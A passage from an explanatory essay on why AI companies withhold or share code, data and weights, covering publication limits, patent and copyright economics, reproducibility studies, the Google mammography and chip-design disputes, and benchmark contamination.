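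The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. Current and former researchers said the company had added layers of review and a six-month delay for generative AI papers it considered strategic. DeepMind still publishes many papers, so outsiders can't tell how many the rules have held back, or which ones. A delayed paper also counts the same in conference totals as one published on time.

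Meta kept sharing for longer, and released the weights of its Llama models from 2023 onwards. But when it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it published only a blog post and a model card (a short standard description of a model), with no technical paper like the one for Llama 3. That July, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

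These reports are anecdotal, and some rely on unnamed employees, but they agree with the figures on notable models. The reported restrictions on papers may keep outsiders from learning that the research exists, whereas OpenAI's GPT-4 report omitted details of a publicly known product.

### Companies that publish no papers

Many AI companies have never taken a leading part in publishing research. In July 2026, John Ioannidis of Stanford University, who studies how science is done, and his colleagues posted a preprint (a paper made public before peer review) titled *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*. It covered all 317 AI unicorns (private companies valued at more than $1 billion) that existed at some point between 1998 and 2025.

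According to 许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, a Chinese news report on the study, the team counted only journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints with a company researcher as first or corresponding author, the positions that usually go to the people who led the work. It found 2,077 publications, a third of them preprints. More than half of the companies had none. In 2025, the companies together produced about one in a thousand AI papers.

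The top 5% of companies received more than 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Yet of OpenAI's staff of about 4,500, only eight had led five or more papers. Ioannidis argued that it was contradictory for a field that claims to be transforming science to publish so little in the scientific literature, which leaves others unable to check its claims.

The study probably makes these companies look more closed than they are. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face pointed out that start-ups often announce their work in blog posts and technical reports, sometimes with code or data attached, and the study did not count these. So a company could release a model with all its training code and still score zero. Ghosh thought where a company publishes mattered less than whether it releases enough code, data or weights for others to check the work and build on it.

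The choice of companies also limits what the finding means. Unicorns are private, so the study leaves out Google, Meta and Microsoft, which publish heavily. Many of the 317 companies presumably sell products built on other firms' models and do little publishable research, so their lack of papers isn't a sign of secrecy. The study shows that high valuations don't depend on published research, but it doesn't measure how much research these companies are keeping back.

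### Do companies publish only what they can afford to share?

Company authors document their conference papers about as well as academics do, yet companies withhold most of what outsiders would need to reproduce their flagship models. One possible explanation is that companies mainly publish work they don't mind others copying, which would make their papers look open however much they keep back.

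Suppose a company finishes 100 research projects in a year, publishes papers on 30, and releases code for 18 of those papers. A university department also finishes 100 projects, but publishes 90 and releases code for 54. A conference that counted papers with code would see the same 60% rate for both, but outsiders would have code for 54 of the university's projects and only 18 of the company's.

The effect is plausible, and the reported limits on publishing at leading companies are direct examples of it, but its size is unknown. A proper test would need a list of all the projects a company finished, including the unpublished ones, and companies don't release such lists. No published study seems to have done this test.

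The falling share of conference papers with a company author is indirect evidence that companies are holding more back, but the share would also fall if academics wrote more and companies published as much as before. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, collected 12,520 AI preprints from 2021 and 44,832 from 2025, and found that academic institutions supplied the largest share.

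In the large study of conference papers by Coakley and colleagues, company papers began to lead in most comparisons of documentation in 2018, five years before the GPT-4 report, so the recent turn to secrecy can't have caused that lead. Companies may have been selective about what they published before 2018 as well, but that doesn't explain why academics were ahead in most comparisons until 2017.

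Papers written with universities may also make companies appear to share more code than they do, if the university partners put it online. Maganur and Kejriwal found that company and university researchers wrote papers together less often than if authors had chosen partners at random, but that doesn't show how many industry conference papers are joint.

The gap could also arise at a company that is equally willing to share its conference papers' code and its flagship models. The code for a conference paper may be a few hundred lines that run on a public dataset. A flagship model depends on much more software, written for the company's own computers, and on data from many sources. The company might release the paper's code but not the software and data behind the model, because they are harder to release and worth more to competitors.

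Comparing papers from the same company could help separate these explanations. If selection is strong, papers on methods close to the company's products should become rarer after it tightens its rules, while papers on other subjects continue as before. Researchers could check this using the reported change at Google DeepMind. Comparing company and university models of the same size would help test the other explanation, but Epoch's list for 2025 contains only one model made by a university alone.

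## Why do companies withhold code and data, and why do some share them?

Companies withhold code and data mainly because competitors could use them and because publishing a dataset can lead to lawsuits. They share when outside use of their work helps them hire staff or sell something else. Privacy and safety are good reasons for withholding some material, but neither explains why companies disclose so little about where their training data came from.

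### Why know-how is hard to sell

A company that makes a useful discovery can rarely sell it, for a reason Arrow (1962) explained in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. Buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have "in effect acquired it without cost."

Suppose an engineer finds that a model makes fewer mistakes if its training ends with the hardest examples. To persuade a rival to buy this trick, her company would have to explain it, and the rival could then use it without paying. Even a rival that paid could pass it on for almost nothing. So the company's best option is to keep the trick secret and use it in its own models.

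Selling access to a finished model over the internet avoids the problem, because customers can try the model before they pay and its answers show little about how the company trained it. However, rivals can train their own models on those answers. Arrow also noted that people who change jobs take information with them. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites figures from the data firm Zeki showing that 60 per cent of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind over the past year went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI.

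Arrow's paradox applies better to methods than to datasets. Leppälä (2013), in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information*, replied that buyers can often judge beforehand whether information is relevant to them, but doubt whether the seller has it and will hand it over honestly. A seller of 50,000 labelled leaf photographs can ease that doubt by showing a hundred of them and promising the rest in a contract. AI companies buy training data this way, for example from news publishers. So if a company could license its dataset but doesn't, it probably earns more by keeping the data from rivals.

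Arrow argued that, for society's benefit, everyone should be able to use finished research for no more than the cost of passing it on. But companies that gave all their research away would have little reason to fund it. Any arrangement that lets them profit, whether through patents or secrecy, leaves some people unable to use the result.

### Patents and trade secrets

An inventor who patents an invention publishes it and in return gets the exclusive right to it for about twenty years. Nur Ahmed, who studies AI research at the University of Arkansas, said that drug companies can publish their findings and still protect them with patents, while AI companies often gain little from disclosure.

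American courts have made some AI patents hard to defend. In April 2025, the appeals court that hears US patent cases struck down four patents on using machine learning to plan live events and television schedules. According to Mintz's *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), a law firm's summary, the court held that applying generic machine learning to a new kind of data doesn't qualify for a patent. By that reasoning, the tomato team from the first section couldn't patent using a standard network on photographs of leaves, but it might still patent a better way to train networks. Another law firm's summary, Winston & Strawn's *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), notes that the court expected machine learning to lead to some patentable improvements.

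The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is the usual example of how a company can lose out by publishing its research. Google published the design in 2017, along with code, and Uszkoreit (2017) announced in *Transformer* that it translated between languages better than earlier designs. Google later obtained patents, including *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks* (2020), but rivals still built their products on the design. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta told 许 that the paper had become a cautionary tale because nobody pays Google for the technology.

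Google may have chosen not to enforce its patents, so the example doesn't prove that they failed. Google has also gained from others' improvements to the design, and nobody knows how soon a rival would have found something similar. But Google couldn't have known in 2017 how much the paper would help competitors, and a company that can't predict which papers will help its rivals most has a reason to restrict many of them.

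The main alternative to a patent is a trade secret. According to the law firm Baker Botts, a trade secret doesn't have to be registered or be new in the way a patented invention must be, and protection can last indefinitely. But Wright, a law student, points out that protection ends when the information becomes public, even by accident. A patent, by contrast, requires the owner to publish the invention. For a dataset in the United States, secrecy is often the best protection available, because a collection of data isn't an invention and copyright doesn't cover facts.

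Companies increasingly rely on trade secrets for AI because US patents alone don't protect it well, according to a report by the consulting firm Cornerstone Research, described in *US patent headwinds driving trade secret shift, foreign enforcement* (Ritti, 2026). Companies also cite trade secrecy when they object to disclosure laws (covered in a later section).

### Lead time

Sometimes a company only needs a head start. Google DeepMind's six-month delay for strategically sensitive papers fits this explanation, because a company that wanted to keep a method secret for good would not publish it at all. According to Nolan, the aim was to stop competitors from benefiting. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and had updated its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to research. But according to the original Financial Times report, researchers also found it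 harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in products, which the wish for a head start doesn't explain.

A company can also gain time by leaving details out of a paper. Gundersen (2019) suggested in *Standing on the Feet of Giants* that competitors might then waste effort working out what was missing. Hicsonmez and colleagues object that the company gains only a little time if the paper has enough detail for others to rebuild the method, and that the paper has little scientific value if it doesn't. This is a good argument about what conferences should accept, but it is less persuasive to a company, because even a few months can be valuable when rivals release new models several times a year.

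### Lawsuits

Publishing a dataset lets copyright owners see which of their works a company copied. Meta's February 2023 paper on the first Llama model listed Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books, among its training sources. That July, the comedian Sarah Silverman and two novelists sued Meta and cited the list in their complaint. Meta's paper on Llama 2, published later that month, said only that the data came from publicly available sources. Meta had presumably written most of that paper before the suit, so the suit probably didn't cause the change, though fear of being sued may have.

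Lists of titles matter because American courts can award up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully copies. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book for roughly 500,000 books, to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated copies. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that the settlement received final approval in July 2026. The judge had found that training on books was fair use, which allows some copying without permission, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic hadn't published a list of its downloads, but the authors' lawyers learned the details from company records during the case, so secrecy can delay such claims but doesn't always prevent them.

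Sharing data also carries a legal risk that training on it doesn't. Even if a company may lawfully train on a novel, it would usually infringe copyright by putting the novel online for others to download. Licences for news archives or photographs can also forbid redistribution. Copyright law still allows a company to disclose what a dataset contains when these rules prevent it from sharing the dataset itself.

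### Privacy

Removing names from personal data often isn't enough to protect people. In 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with each user's name replaced by a number. Reporters at The New York Times soon identified one woman from her searches, and AOL withdrew the data. Conversations with chatbots can contain far more about a person than searches do.

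Privacy is a strong reason not to share users' conversations or medical records. It is a weaker reason to withhold text that is already public on the web, although collecting that text in one place can make people easier to look up. It is hardly a reason to keep secret which kinds of data a company used, because a company could disclose that 5% of its training text came from users' conversations without revealing any of those conversations.

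### Misuse and security

The best-known early case of withholding a model for safety is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and fake news. It also held back the training data and training code. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. About six months after the announcement, two recent graduates of Brown University had already published a model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing and their own imitation of the dataset. It is not known whether the delay prevented any harm.

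The argument for withholding models is stronger now because the best models can find and exploit security flaws in software, which GPT-2 could not. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) summarises the case against releasing weights: users can remove a model's safeguards, and the developer can't repair flaws in copies people already downloaded. Defenders reply that open weights act as a check on large technology companies and spread the economic benefits of AI more widely. The paper cites a poll in which AI experts were split on whether to ban open-source models that people could use to create weapons of mass destruction.

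How much a company achieves by withholding a model also depends on what others release. If the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, as they seemed to be in September 2026, then keeping a model closed mostly delays misuse. A delay can still help, for example by giving software companies time to fix the flaws the new model can find.

The safety argument for withholding is stronger for weights than for code or data. Training code helps only people who can also pay for the computing. A list of data sources helps an attacker even less, with one exception. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that for about $60 they could have taken control of 0.01% of the images in a large public dataset. The dataset was a list of web addresses, some on expired domains that anyone could buy and use to host different images. This is a good reason to be careful with a complete list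 of addresses, but not to hide that a dataset includes novels or news articles.

### The cost of cleaning up code

Before releasing code, a company has to document it and remove passwords and links to internal systems. After the release, someone has to fix errors and answer questions. Gundersen counted this work among the main barriers to sharing for individual researchers, who got little credit for it in 2019. He also wondered whether companies have higher standards for code than universities and would rather release nothing than something rough.

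Hicsonmez and colleagues don't accept lack of time as an excuse, because messy code may produce unreliable results. Outsiders can often work with rough code. In the replication study described in the first section, badly organised code was not associated with failure to reproduce the results. So the time needed to clean up code is a weak reason to withhold it for a conference paper.

The cost of release is a better reason to withhold the training code for a flagship model, because that code may depend on software written for one company's data centres. But Meta and Google paid for years of work on PyTorch and TensorFlow and gave both away, so they will spend heavily on shared code when they expect something in return.

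### An invented example

A company can gain from one release and lose from another. Suppose it makes $20 million a year in profit from an app that diagnoses crop diseases. It owns a software library that prepares photographs for training and a collection of five million photographs labelled by experts. The table shows how releasing each might change its yearly profit. All the numbers are invented.

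| Effect on yearly profit | Release the library | Release the photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Improvements made by outsiders | +$0.4 million | +$0.5 million |
| Easier hiring | +$0.5 million | $0 |
| Preparing files and answering questions | −$0.3 million | −$0.1 million |
| Profit lost to rivals | −$0.2 million | −$5.0 million |
| Expected cost of lawsuits | $0 | −$0.4 million |
| Total | +$0.4 million | −$5.0 million |

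Rivals can write their own library in a few months, so getting the company's for free helps them only a little. Collecting the photographs would take them years, and with the company's photographs they could match the app's accuracy and take a quarter of its profit. The estimated cost of lawsuits is based on a 2% chance each year of a $20 million claim over photographs the company copied without permission.

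Now suppose that the company gives the app away and makes its money from drones that photograph crops. It has no app profit to lose, and better free diagnosis might sell enough drones that releasing the photographs would raise its profit by $3 million a year, even after the other costs. Releasing the same photographs would now be profitable because the company sells something that people use alongside them.

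The table doesn't include what everyone else gains. Farmers might save far more than $5 million a year if several good apps competed on price, but the company that released the photographs would receive none of that money.

### What companies gain by sharing

Many researchers want to publish, so allowing it can help a company hire. Gundersen cites Apple, which dropped its rule against publishing research so that it could compete for AI staff. Sharing software helps too, because people who learned a company's tools at university can start work quickly.

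Recruitment seems to be a weaker motive for openness now, because a company can evidently recruit well without it. Anthropic and OpenAI disclose very little about how they make their models, but in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, and OpenAI hired nearly six. Nolan reports that in 2022–23 DeepMind accounted for 49% of research and advanced-engineering hires across Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but by 2025–26 its share was only 18.6%. Zeki's researchers think that DeepMind's tighter publication rules may have contributed, but current and former staff also mentioned rivals' cash offers, low morale and the prospect of shares in companies about to go public.

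Sharing can also build a company's reputation. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that conference papers with public code had, on average, more than twice as many citations as papers without it. Better papers may be more likely to come with code, so the difference doesn't show that releasing code attracts citations. Gundersen suggested that a reputation for good research may help a company sell its products.

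A company may give software away so that it becomes the standard. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg made this argument to investors in 2024, saying that when other companies build on Meta's software, Meta can more easily bring their innovations into its own products (quoted in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, 2025). He was talking about tools and models. The argument doesn't extend to training data, which other companies can't build on in the same way.

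Other companies give away one thing to sell another, like the drone maker in the example. Alibaba lets anyone download the weights of its Qwen models and charges customers to run them on its cloud service. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that others had published more than 150,000 models derived from Qwen by August 2026. Nvidia releases its Nemotron models with much of their training data and sells the chips that AI models run on.

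Xu and colleagues also built a mathematical model of when openness pays. A developer sets a price and decides how much to publish, a customer builds a product on the developer's model, and a rival appears later. Publishing more makes the developer's model easier to adapt, so the customer uses it more, but it also makes switching to the rival easier. How much the developer should publish depends on how much the customer's experience with the original model makes it cheaper to stay:

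- If experience counts for little, the customer will leave anyway, so the developer publishes everything and charges a high price while it can.
- If it counts for more, the developer can keep the customer by publishing less.
- If it counts for a great deal, the developer charges a low price and can publish more again, because the customer would lose too much by leaving.

This is theory, not evidence about real companies. In the theory, openness means whatever helps customers adapt a finished AI model, so it may explain why companies release weights and tools, but it explains little about whether they share training data.

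Companies change what they share as their position changes. Meta released Llama's weights through 2025 but did not release Muse Spark's when it launched that model in April 2026. OpenAI moved partly in the other direction in August 2025, when it released the weights of its gpt-oss models but kept its flagship models closed. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) notes that companies may also open models to cut costs or to reach customers who can't pay much.

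Giving a model away also hurts rivals less than one might expect. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that many users still pay several times as much for closed models as for open ones. Switching is costly, and some customers want a supplier they can hold accountable if something goes wrong.

### Which stated reasons fit what companies do

In the conference papers that Gundersen examined, the group with company authors shared training data far more often than code, which is surprising if data is worth more to competitors. The most likely reason is that these authors tested their methods on public datasets, as Coakley and colleagues found most papers do. The finding therefore doesn't show that companies are willing to share the data behind their products. Gundersen also wondered whether companies withheld code because they didn't want to support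 it, or because they worried that it would reveal every setting in the experiment.

Safety explains companies' behaviour less well. If it were the main reason for secrecy, companies would be most careful with weights and most open about data sources. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba did the reverse with the flagship models in the 2025 transparency index, releasing the weights but disclosing almost nothing about the data. OpenAI's gpt-oss is an even clearer case, because OpenAI judged the weights safe enough to publish but released neither the training data nor a detailed account of its sources. For closed flagship models, safety and profit are both reasons to withhold the weights, so withholding them doesn't show which mattered more.

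Companies defend withholding data by arguing that it is part of their technology. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge in March 2023 that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI kept it private for much the same reason it kept the size of its models private. He also said that competition was a more important reason than safety for withholding details of GPT-4, though he expected that to change. The argument has some merit, since choosing and cleaning data takes skill and money. IBM spent twice as much on processing the data for one small model as on the main training run.

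But this justifies secrecy about how a company filters and mixes its data more than secrecy about where the data came from. Fear of lawsuits is a better explanation for hiding sources, but not a complete one. Licensed data carries little copyright risk, yet only one of the 13 companies in the index, IBM, named its main sources of it. Some of the licences may be confidential, or companies may not want rivals to approach the same suppliers. IBM sells mainly to businesses, which have reason to worry about copyright claims over the models they use, so naming its sources may help it sell to them.

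## What is lost when outsiders cannot rerun a company's work?

Outsiders who cannot rerun a company's work can still try to rebuild it from the published description, but this usually takes much longer and fails more often. When it fails, nobody can easily tell whether the original claim or the rebuilt version was at fault. This problem was central to two long disputes over Google papers in *Nature*. With the largest language models, outsiders also can't check whether a high test score reflects ability or memorization.

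### How often outsiders reproduce AI papers

Two experiments give an idea of what is lost when code and data are missing. Their results are not broken down by the authors' employer, so they describe AI papers in general.

The replication study described in the first section covered the most cited experimental AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016. Gundersen and colleagues did not contact the original authors, because they thought the published material should be enough. The table shows how the 22 attempts ended.

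| What the original team shared | Papers | Fully reproduced | Partly reproduced | Different results | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

These categories have loose criteria. A paper counted as a full success if every experiment the team finished agreed with the original, even if others were left unfinished, and the team finished all the experiments for only three of the 22 papers. A partial success needed only one experiment to agree. For one paper, the team finished about eight of 68 experiments, and one of them agreed. If sharing code made no difference, a gap at least this wide between the two groups would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

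For *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried over several years to reimplement the methods in 255 papers without looking at the original code, even when it had been released. He counted a paper as reproduced if his own program confirmed at least three quarters of its claims, and 162 papers (63.5%) met this standard.

Help from authors seemed to matter a great deal. Raff wrote to authors about 50 of the papers he tried to reproduce. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied (85%), but only one of the 24 whose authors did not. He probably wrote mostly when he was stuck, since he reproduced 46% of these 50 papers and 68% of the rest. Authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers, so their replies may explain only part of the difference.

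When Raff tried to reproduce papers without using their code, those with released code were not significantly easier to reproduce than those without. One doubt about the smaller study is that researchers who release code may simply be more careful. If they were, their papers should have been easier to reproduce from the text alone, so Raff's result suggests that the code itself helped.

Raff had a higher success rate without code (63.5%) than Gundersen and colleagues had with data alone (33%), but he chose papers that interested him, many of them on well-known algorithms, and had no time limit. His longest effort took four and a half years, on and off. Gundersen and colleagues covered a wider range of subjects and stopped after 40 hours, so their results partly reflect how much time code saves. A paper that nobody can rebuild in a week may still be correct, but few people will spend longer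 than that checking it.

Raff never reproduced a paper that needed a computing cluster, although he had access to one, and this finding matters especially for companies. He suspected that such papers leave out details of how the cluster was set up, or that the available software was not good enough, but he had too little evidence to decide between these explanations.

### An estimate for 2024 and its margin of error

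Coakley and colleagues used the smaller study to estimate how many papers at the five main AI conferences are reproducible. They assumed that outsiders could reproduce 86% (six out of seven) of the 64% of 2024 papers with both open code and open data, and 33% (five out of fifteen) of the 27% with open data only. They left the remaining 9%, which used private data, out of the total:

0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 ≈ 0.55 + 0.09 = 0.64

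The same calculation for 2014 gives 28%. Because Coakley and colleagues used the same two success rates for every year, the whole rise comes from increased sharing. They assumed that sharing helps as much as the small study suggests, so their estimate is not separate evidence that it helps.

They call the estimate "highly uncertain", and it rests on only 22 papers. If one more of the seven papers with code and data had failed, the success rate for that group would have been 71%, and the estimate for 2024 would have fallen from 64% to about 55%. The 95% confidence interval is 49% to 97% for that group, where six of seven succeeded, and 15% to 58% for the other fifteen papers, where five succeeded. Using both low ends gives an estimate of 35%, and using both high ends gives 78%. This range is somewhat too wide, because both rates are unlikely to be at the same extreme, but it gives a fair idea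 of the uncertainty.

Counting only full successes would lower the estimate to about 48%. The share of papers with usable code is also probably lower than Coakley and colleagues counted, for the reasons given in the second section. If half the papers had both code and data and 41% had data only, the estimate would be about 57%. The two success rates also come from highly cited papers, which may be better than average, and those papers were eight to twelve years old in 2024.

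For a flagship model whose maker withholds both the training code and the data, this method gives no estimate at all.

### Google's breast-cancer screening model

In January 2020, *Nature* published a paper by Scott McKinney and colleagues, mostly at Google, on an AI system that looks for cancer in mammograms (breast X-rays). They reported that it did better than radiologists in some comparisons. They did not release the training code, which they said had "a large number of dependencies on internal tooling, infrastructure and hardware". They thought their written description would let others replicate the work with ordinary software.

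Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, disagreed. The system combined three networks, but Google's paper gave the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each adjustment, for only one of them. It also left out the settings for the random changes Google made to the training images. The critics accepted that Google might be unable to publish patients' scans, but argued that it could still release the code for others to read, even if the code would not run outside Google. They said it could also release the system's prediction for each scan alongside the correct answer, so that others could redo the statistics. If the data had to stay private, they argued, a few trained independent investigators should be able to see it. Without such steps, they wrote, the paper was a "promotion of a closed technology".

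McKinney and colleagues replied in the same issue. Any researcher could apply to use their largest source of data, a British collection that Google had helped to fund, and another group had already published results from it. The American scans belonged to a hospital system, so Google had no right to share them. Most of the code built on software that Google had already made public, and McKinney and colleagues considered much of the rest, which moved data around and ran the training on Google's computers, to be of "scant scientific value". They would not release the model because regulators usually treat such software as a medical device and its weights might reveal information about patients. They added that companies must be able to earn money from medical technology to keep developing it.

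The critics got Google to publish the missing settings in an addendum, but Google released neither the code nor the model, and *Nature* let the paper stand. (A later section covers a similar dispute at the journal in 2024, over AlphaFold 3.) Google had a strong case for withholding the scans and a reasonable one for withholding the model. Its case for withholding the code was weaker, because code of little scientific value is also unlikely to be a valuable secret, and patients' privacy is no reason to withhold it. In its reply, Google did not address the request for predictions and correct answers.

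Wu and colleagues found that 74% of papers on AI for healthcare used private data or shared no code. They cite Google's system as an example of one whose results are almost impossible to verify. That is fair for the results on American scans, but less so for those on British scans, which researchers can apply to use.

Later studies tested the system on new patients. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran a later version on the mammograms of 115,973 women from five British screening services. The system flagged 54% of the cancers that doctors found at screening or in the following 39 months, compared with 44% for the first human reader. It correctly cleared 94.3% of healthy women, slightly below the reader's 95.2%.

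The team then ran the system at 12 London sites without letting it affect anyone's care. At the two services involved, it would at first have called back 11.3% and 12.3% of women for further tests, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The team had set the system's threshold using scans from 2016, and by 2023 the scans had changed. After they adjusted the threshold, the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. O'Hare, writing for Imperial College London, notes that the system would still have called back more women than the human readers did.

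These results support the claim that such a system can match radiologists. But they came six years later and concern a different version, and Google staff were among the researchers. They can't show whether the figures in the original paper were right, and no outsider has published a rerun of the 2020 experiment.

### Google's chip-design method

The dispute over Google's method for designing computer chips was longer and more bitter. Before a company makes a chip, engineers decide where to put the memory blocks and other large components. The layout affects wire length, and therefore the chip's speed and power use. Engineers can spend months on it. In 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* in *Nature*. They reported that their program took less than six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those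 of human engineers on all key measures.

Google first trained the program, which learned by trial and error, on 20 blocks from its own AI chips. The company released code for the method in early 2022, but not those blocks or the resulting weights.

A Google team led by Satrajit Chatterjee wrote a paper arguing that older methods did as well or better. Google refused to let the team publish it, saying the paper did not meet its standards, and dismissed Chatterjee in March 2022. He sued the company.

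In 2023, Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, published a detailed outside test of Google's chip-design method. Google had released part of the software only as a compiled program, which computers can run but people cannot easily read, so the team had to work out what it did and write a replacement. On the public chip designs they tried, Google's method usually did worse than human experts, a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that tries random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help. The team also pointed out that Google's code took starting positions for the components from a commercial design tool, a step the *Nature* paper had not mentioned.

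Google's fullest answer was a 2024 paper, *That Chip Has Sailed*, which argued that the San Diego team had not run the method as published. According to the paper, the team had skipped the practice stage, used much less computing power, stopped training too early and tested chips based on older manufacturing technology. It also argued that the starting positions served only to group small components together, and that the method worked as well without them. In the San Diego team's defence, the practice blocks were private, and Google had written in its notes to the code that the program did about as well on one public design without any practice.

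In September 2023, Kahng retracted the favourable commentary that *Nature* had printed alongside the original paper, and the journal warned readers that critics had questioned the paper's performance claims. A year later, *Nature* removed the warning and published an addendum in which the authors described the method more fully. Google also released the weights from the practice stage, and its authors said the journal's review had gone entirely in their favour. Critics were not persuaded, and that November Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, set out the case against the paper in *Communications of the ACM*. Google's authors noted that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools.

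Google says that it has used the method in several generations of its AI chips, but outsiders can't repeat the comparison with its engineers' layouts because the designs are private. The San Diego team's 2023 results come from public designs, but they don't show how well the method does after the practice stage. Releasing the 20 blocks would have let the team run the method as published, but it would also have given competitors parts of Google's chip designs. Google could have avoided much of the dispute with the San Diego team by also practising and testing on public designs and publishing those results from the start.

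The released code did help, even though it was incomplete. Without it, outsiders would probably not have learned about the starting positions.

### Test questions in the training data

Language models raise a further problem, called train-test overlap or contamination. Companies collect much of their training text from the web, where the questions in popular tests circulate, often with their answers, so a model may have been trained on the same questions used to test it.

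Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and a model can correctly answer 60% of questions it wasn't trained on. If its training data included 300 of the test questions and it has memorized all their answers, it will get those 300 right plus 60% of the other 700, for a score of 72%. A rival that was trained on none of the questions and scores 68% is the better model but will appear worse.

An outsider who had the training data could search it for the test questions, although translated or reworded copies are harder to find. But Hicsonmez and colleagues point out that someone who has only the weights can hardly tell what data or training procedure produced them.

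Outsiders can also write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score drops. In 2024, researchers at the company Scale AI wrote about a thousand new school mathematics problems modelled on a popular test. Some models did clearly worse on the new problems, while the leading ones did about as well as on the original test. Such checks provide useful evidence, but they are expensive and cover one test at a time. A drop can also mean that the new questions are harder. Once published, the new questions can end up in the next model's training data.

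Companies can measure the overlap between tests and their training data themselves. OpenAI reported it for many tests in its 2020 paper on GPT-3 and admitted that a programming error had left much of it in the training data. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies in 2025 and found that none adequately disclosed the overlap for its flagship model.

The reasons for secrecy in the previous section don't justify this omission. A company could publish the percentage of each test's questions that it found in its training data without revealing anything else about the data. Outsiders would have to trust the figure, but they could at least compare companies. With a fully open model such as Olmo 3, they can search the training data themselves.

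Secrecy also affects scientists who study these models. Gundersen and colleagues warn that when a company releases neither code nor training data, other researchers can't find out what causes a behaviour they observe. They may not even be able to repeat their own experiments. In March 2023, OpenAI gave a few days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a programming model used in about a hundred academic papers. After complaints, it kept the model available to researchers.

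### Do products and rivals make sharing unnecessary?

Users can judge some products without seeing how the company made them. Programmers, for example, can often tell quickly whether a chatbot's code works. Judging the results is much harder in cancer screening, where a missed tumour may come to light only years later, which is why Kelly and colleagues needed 39 months of medical records. A working product also doesn't show that the company's explanation for its success is right. Google's chips work, so the layouts were good enough to use, but an older method might have done as well or better.

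Rivals do rebuild some important methods, and their success helps confirm the original work, but they can't be expected to do this for every method that matters. Two graduates rebuilt GPT-2 within months, and Raff's results suggest that a determined programmer can rebuild most methods that don't need a cluster. The methods behind flagship models do need one, and few organisations can afford to try. A company that tries to copy a rival's method also has little reason to publish the result, especially if it fails. As the chip dispute showed, even a published failure may not settle anything, because the original team can always reply that the copy was faulty.

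Coakley and colleagues argue that if rivals can rebuild a method from the paper, releasing the code gives away no further secrets, though the authors may lose their head start on follow-up research.

### What code alone does not guarantee

Public code doesn't always make a result reproducible. Gundersen and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to reproduce eight language-processing papers that had public code and data, which succeeded for only two. That study defined success differently, so its rate isn't directly comparable with their own 86% (six out of seven), but it is another reason to treat their figure with caution.

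The code may also do something different from what the paper describes. Hicsonmez and colleagues report that authors sometimes leave out steps that raised their score, such as combining the answers of several models. Other authors train on the test data by mistake, or run the training many times and publish only the best result. Someone who reruns the code may get the same number and miss the problem. If the tomato team from the first section had accidentally trained on some of its test photographs, its scripts would produce the same inflated 92% on anyone's computer. Outsiders could find the mistake only by reading the code closely.

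Data preparation causes similar trouble. Wu and colleagues note that research teams clean and select the same hospital records in different ways, so their scores differ even on the same task.

A successful rerun also gives little evidence of how a system will perform under new conditions. If Google had released everything behind its breast-cancer system, outsiders could have confirmed how well it read the scans in the original study. They still would not have learned that it would call back two to three times as many London women as the first human reader did in 2023, if its threshold were based on scans from 2016.

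## Should companies have to hand over their core datasets?

No law yet requires AI companies to publish the data behind their main products, and such a broad rule would be hard to justify. Publishing a dataset lets outsiders find things its owner missed, including illegal images. But companies often have no right to give away the material they copied, and narrower measures would bring most of the same benefits. The closest existing requirements are two orders, one American and one European, that make Google give rivals some of its search data. Google is appealing both.

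### What outsiders found in LAION-5B

The best evidence for publishing datasets comes from LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION released in 2022. It covers about 5.85 billion images, and developers used parts of it to train the popular image generator Stable Diffusion. According to Data Phoenix, each entry pairs a link to an image, rather than the image itself, with the text that described it on the original web page.

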